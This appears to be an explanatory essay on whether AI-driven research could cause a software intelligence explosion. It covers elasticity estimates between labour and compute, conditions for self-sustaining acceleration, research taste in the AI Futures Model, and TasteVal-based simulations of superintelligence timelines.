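### When research speeds itself up

The ceiling matters most if AI systems improve the software they run on, because L then grows without anyone hiring staff or buying chips. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software further, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that the first effect could outweigh the second and cause a software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating without extra hardware. Their case rests on estimates of the returns to software research, according to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a follow-up by Davidson and Thomas Houlden.

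Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this feedback into an equation:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms and θ is a constant. The exponent φ reflects how past progress affects the difficulty of further progress, and λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts. Once AI systems can do all the work of human researchers, L grows in proportion to A, because better algorithms let the same chips run more of these systems.

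If σ is above 1, output F eventually grows in proportion to A too, and the growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(φ+λ−1). If φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, each doubling of A raises its growth rate by about 7%, so each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. If λ is 0.4 instead, each doubling takes about 7% longer. Acceleration therefore requires φ + λ > 1. Whitfill and Wu consider the evidence on this condition mixed, but they think it could hold.

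At σ = 1, the condition is φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, where γ is the weight on compute. With equal weights, the accelerating example now gives 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, so progress slows. Below σ = 1, F has a ceiling, so endless acceleration requires φ > 1. But if φ > 1, a fixed number of human researchers would already be enough for an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Eth and Davidson's argument therefore holds only if labour can replace experiments fairly easily, or if better AI researchers keep raising T. Even with a ceiling, research could speed up greatly for a time. At σ = 0.8 and equal weights, extra labour alone could raise research output up to 16-fold before the shortage of compute prevented further gains.

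### Opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that minimises its costs should choose its inputs so that

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. If compute per employee rises proportionally faster than wages rise relative to the price of compute, σ is above 1. They fitted this line to 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and got a σ of 2.58 with a standard error of 0.34. That would make labour and compute strong substitutes.

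They then replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, and estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is compatible with zero, which would mean that extra thinking adds nothing without more large experiments.

The same purchases can support both answers, depending on the measure of compute. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a hypothetical company buys 100 times as much per researcher. Measured in raw compute, σ is ln 100 / ln 10 = 2. But suppose the company's largest training run has also grown 100-fold. Each researcher can then run the same number of frontier-size experiments as before, although each experiment costs ten times as much relative to wages. The company did not replace these experiments with labour when they became more expensive,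 so σ measured in frontier-size experiments is 0.

The choice between the two versions depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu don't settle this, and their data are hardly good enough to settle it. Their headcounts include staff who do no research, and some wages come from job advertisements. They also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024.

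That assumption holds the number of frontier-size experiments constant throughout the data, so the second estimate can reflect only changes in headcount. Whitfill and Wu warn that it could be badly wrong. The first estimate uses better data. But adding the size of training runs to the calculation changed σ completely, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu later wrote with seven other economists, calls these findings inconclusive. It suggests giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive. The cheapest alternative is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If labour and compute have equal weights, doubling only the researchers raises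 output by 33% at σ = 0.5 and 46% at σ = 2, and managers would have to tell these gains apart. Asking about ten times the researchers would make the difference clearer (1.8 times the output at σ = 0.5, and 4.3 times at σ = 2), but few managers have experienced such a change.

### The case for a compute bottleneck

People who expect a bottleneck argue that even the best ideas eventually need testing in experiments that use a lot of compute. As the largest models grow, these experiments have to grow too, since the value of some improvements can only be seen at scale. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, better algorithms make experiments and full training runs more efficient in the same proportion, so a company can still run only the same number of frontier-size experiments.

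This argument depends on how well researchers can extrapolate from small runs. Whitfill and Wu represent this ability with a factor x. If a company can predict full-size results from runs a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000 and the company can run 1,000 times as many useful experiments. A constant x changes neither their estimate of σ nor the conditions for an explosion. But if AI systems extrapolate better than people, x rises as they improve and has the same effect as a rising T. Guo and colleagues give a modest example, an agent that learned to choose settings for large runs from the results of small ones.

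The final training run can also become a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula,

capability = min(A, X) · X

where X is training compute. If X is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. They base this possibility on the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that algorithmic progress has favoured large training runs. Better experiments would not help here, because the missing compute is in the final run.

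Some models of an intelligence explosion leave out these limits. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) analyses only the conditions under which AI labour can replace human labour. It acknowledges that experiment compute could be a strong complement to both, so its conditions for an explosion apply only where compute does not limit progress.

### How laboratories divide their compute

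There is little public data on how AI developers divide compute between experiments and final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. They cite similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of openly documented models. Whitfill and Wu's assumption implies 25% for experiments and 75% for training.

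Definitions may explain part of the conflict, because You's figure counts as experiments all training that didn't directly shape a released product's weights. A wrong ratio would not by itself bias Whitfill and Wu's estimates, since multiplying research compute by a constant changes only the constant in their equation. But a ratio that changed over the years could distort both estimates.

If You's estimate is right, cancelling every final training run would have increased OpenAI's experiment compute by only a ninth. This doesn't show that reasoning can't replace experiments. A company may run many experiments because it has no substitute for them, or because compute has been cheap compared with researchers' time.

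Automated AI researchers also need chips to reason, so when the supply is fixed, their reasoning leaves less compute for the experiments they propose. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for how much laboratories spend on this reasoning, but they quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. They also cite an estimate that total chip capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, which would ease a compute bottleneck even if reasoning did not improve.

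### How much each new model has to help

Instead of estimating σ, Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a more capable model has to speed up research before progress can accelerate on its own. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress keeps getting faster with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

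return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of ln(A) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. Assuming that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by e (about 2.7) adds 6.5 ECI points, each additional point has to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make research at Anthropic at least 15% more productive.

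Cunningham and colleagues estimate that productivity has actually risen by about 9% per point. They base this on reports from Anthropic staff that Claude made them four times as productive, after models had gained 16 points since early 2025 (ln 4 / 16 = 0.087). Productivity would have had to rise nearly 12-fold over those 16 points to reach the threshold. They conclude that acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, although the gain per point seems to be growing.

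That conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. They also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency across all stages of training grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the other values unchanged, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the 9% estimate would exceed it. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points is about 4% per point, which is below either threshold.

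How laboratories split their research spending also matters. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, one ECI point adds γ·S to research effort, where S is the share of research spending that pays for running AI researchers and γ (not the weight in Whitfill and Wu's formula) measures how much a point improves those researchers. The formula assumes that companies minimise costs, in which case an input's share of spending equals the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more of it. Estimates of γ range from 0.15 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, laboratories would have to spend more than half their research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold. The calculation doesn't include the possibility that better thinking makes each experiment more useful, because Cunningham and colleagues leave research taste to future work.

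### Taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's AI Futures Model does allow this. *AI futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025) describes three stages. In the first, AI systems learn to do all of a company's coding. In the second, their research taste, which includes choosing research directions as well as experiments, reaches the level of the best human researcher. In the third, they improve themselves until they run into limits or reach artificial superintelligence (ASI), defined as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

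In the model, faster coding lets a company run experiments sooner, but further speedups help less and less because experiment compute is limited. Better research taste raises the value of each experiment, so the same compute produces more progress. The model can therefore include a compute bottleneck for coding and still predict rapid acceleration.

In a taste-only singularity, each doubling of AI capabilities takes less time than the last because research taste improves, with no further improvement in coding and no extra compute. This happens if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Suppose each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research effort as the one before. If taste improves 1.6-fold during a doubling, the next doubling takes 94% as long (1.5/1.6), but if taste improves only 1.4-fold, it takes 107% as long.

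The model's developers say that only some of its parameter values are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, says he trusts the model less on the speed of this final acceleration than on the timing of earlier milestones.

### Adding TasteVal's trend

TasteVal offers a measurement to replace one of those guesses. Kokotajlo's parameters from August 2026 imply that taste doubles about every 8 ECI points. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the compute multiplier has doubled every 4.6 points since GPT-5.2. They put this rate into the AI Futures Model and ran 10,000 simulations:

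| Result | Kokotajlo's parameters | With TasteVal's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of ASI | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Probability of ASI before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn call these results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". They assume the recent trend will continue and that gains on their single-GPU tasks carry over at the same rate to research at leading laboratories. They also assume that skills they didn't measure, such as choosing which problems to work on, will improve just as fast. These assumptions could make the results too high, but the trend could also understate future progress if laboratories have not yet trained models specifically for taste.

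The measurement is also uncertain. The 95% interval for the doubling is 3.1 to 8.8 points, which includes Kokotajlo's original figure of about 8. Before GPT-5.2, the multiplier doubled only every 15.7 points, about half as fast as he assumes. The rise from 51% to 88% therefore depends entirely on models released since December 2025.

Jaffe and Sherburn also added taste to Cunningham and colleagues' model. A doubling every 4.6 points raises effective experiment compute by ln 2 / 4.6 = 0.151 per point. If AI systems direct all experiments, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes

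γ · (share spent on AI researchers) + 0.151 · (share spent on experiments) > 0.154

Suppose γ is 0.25 and a fully automated laboratory splits its spending equally between the two. The left side is 0.125 + 0.076 = 0.20, so acceleration is self-sustaining. If a third of the spending goes to human researchers and a third to each of the others, the left side falls to 0.13 and the condition fails. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that a fully automated laboratory would meet the condition for almost any split if γ is above about 0.21. If a third of spending went to people and more than about 30% to experiments, the laboratory would not meet it at any value of γ in the estimated range.

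Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of training models. If half of research spending went to experiments, the share spent on people would have to fall below about 24% to meet the condition, even with γ at 0.3.
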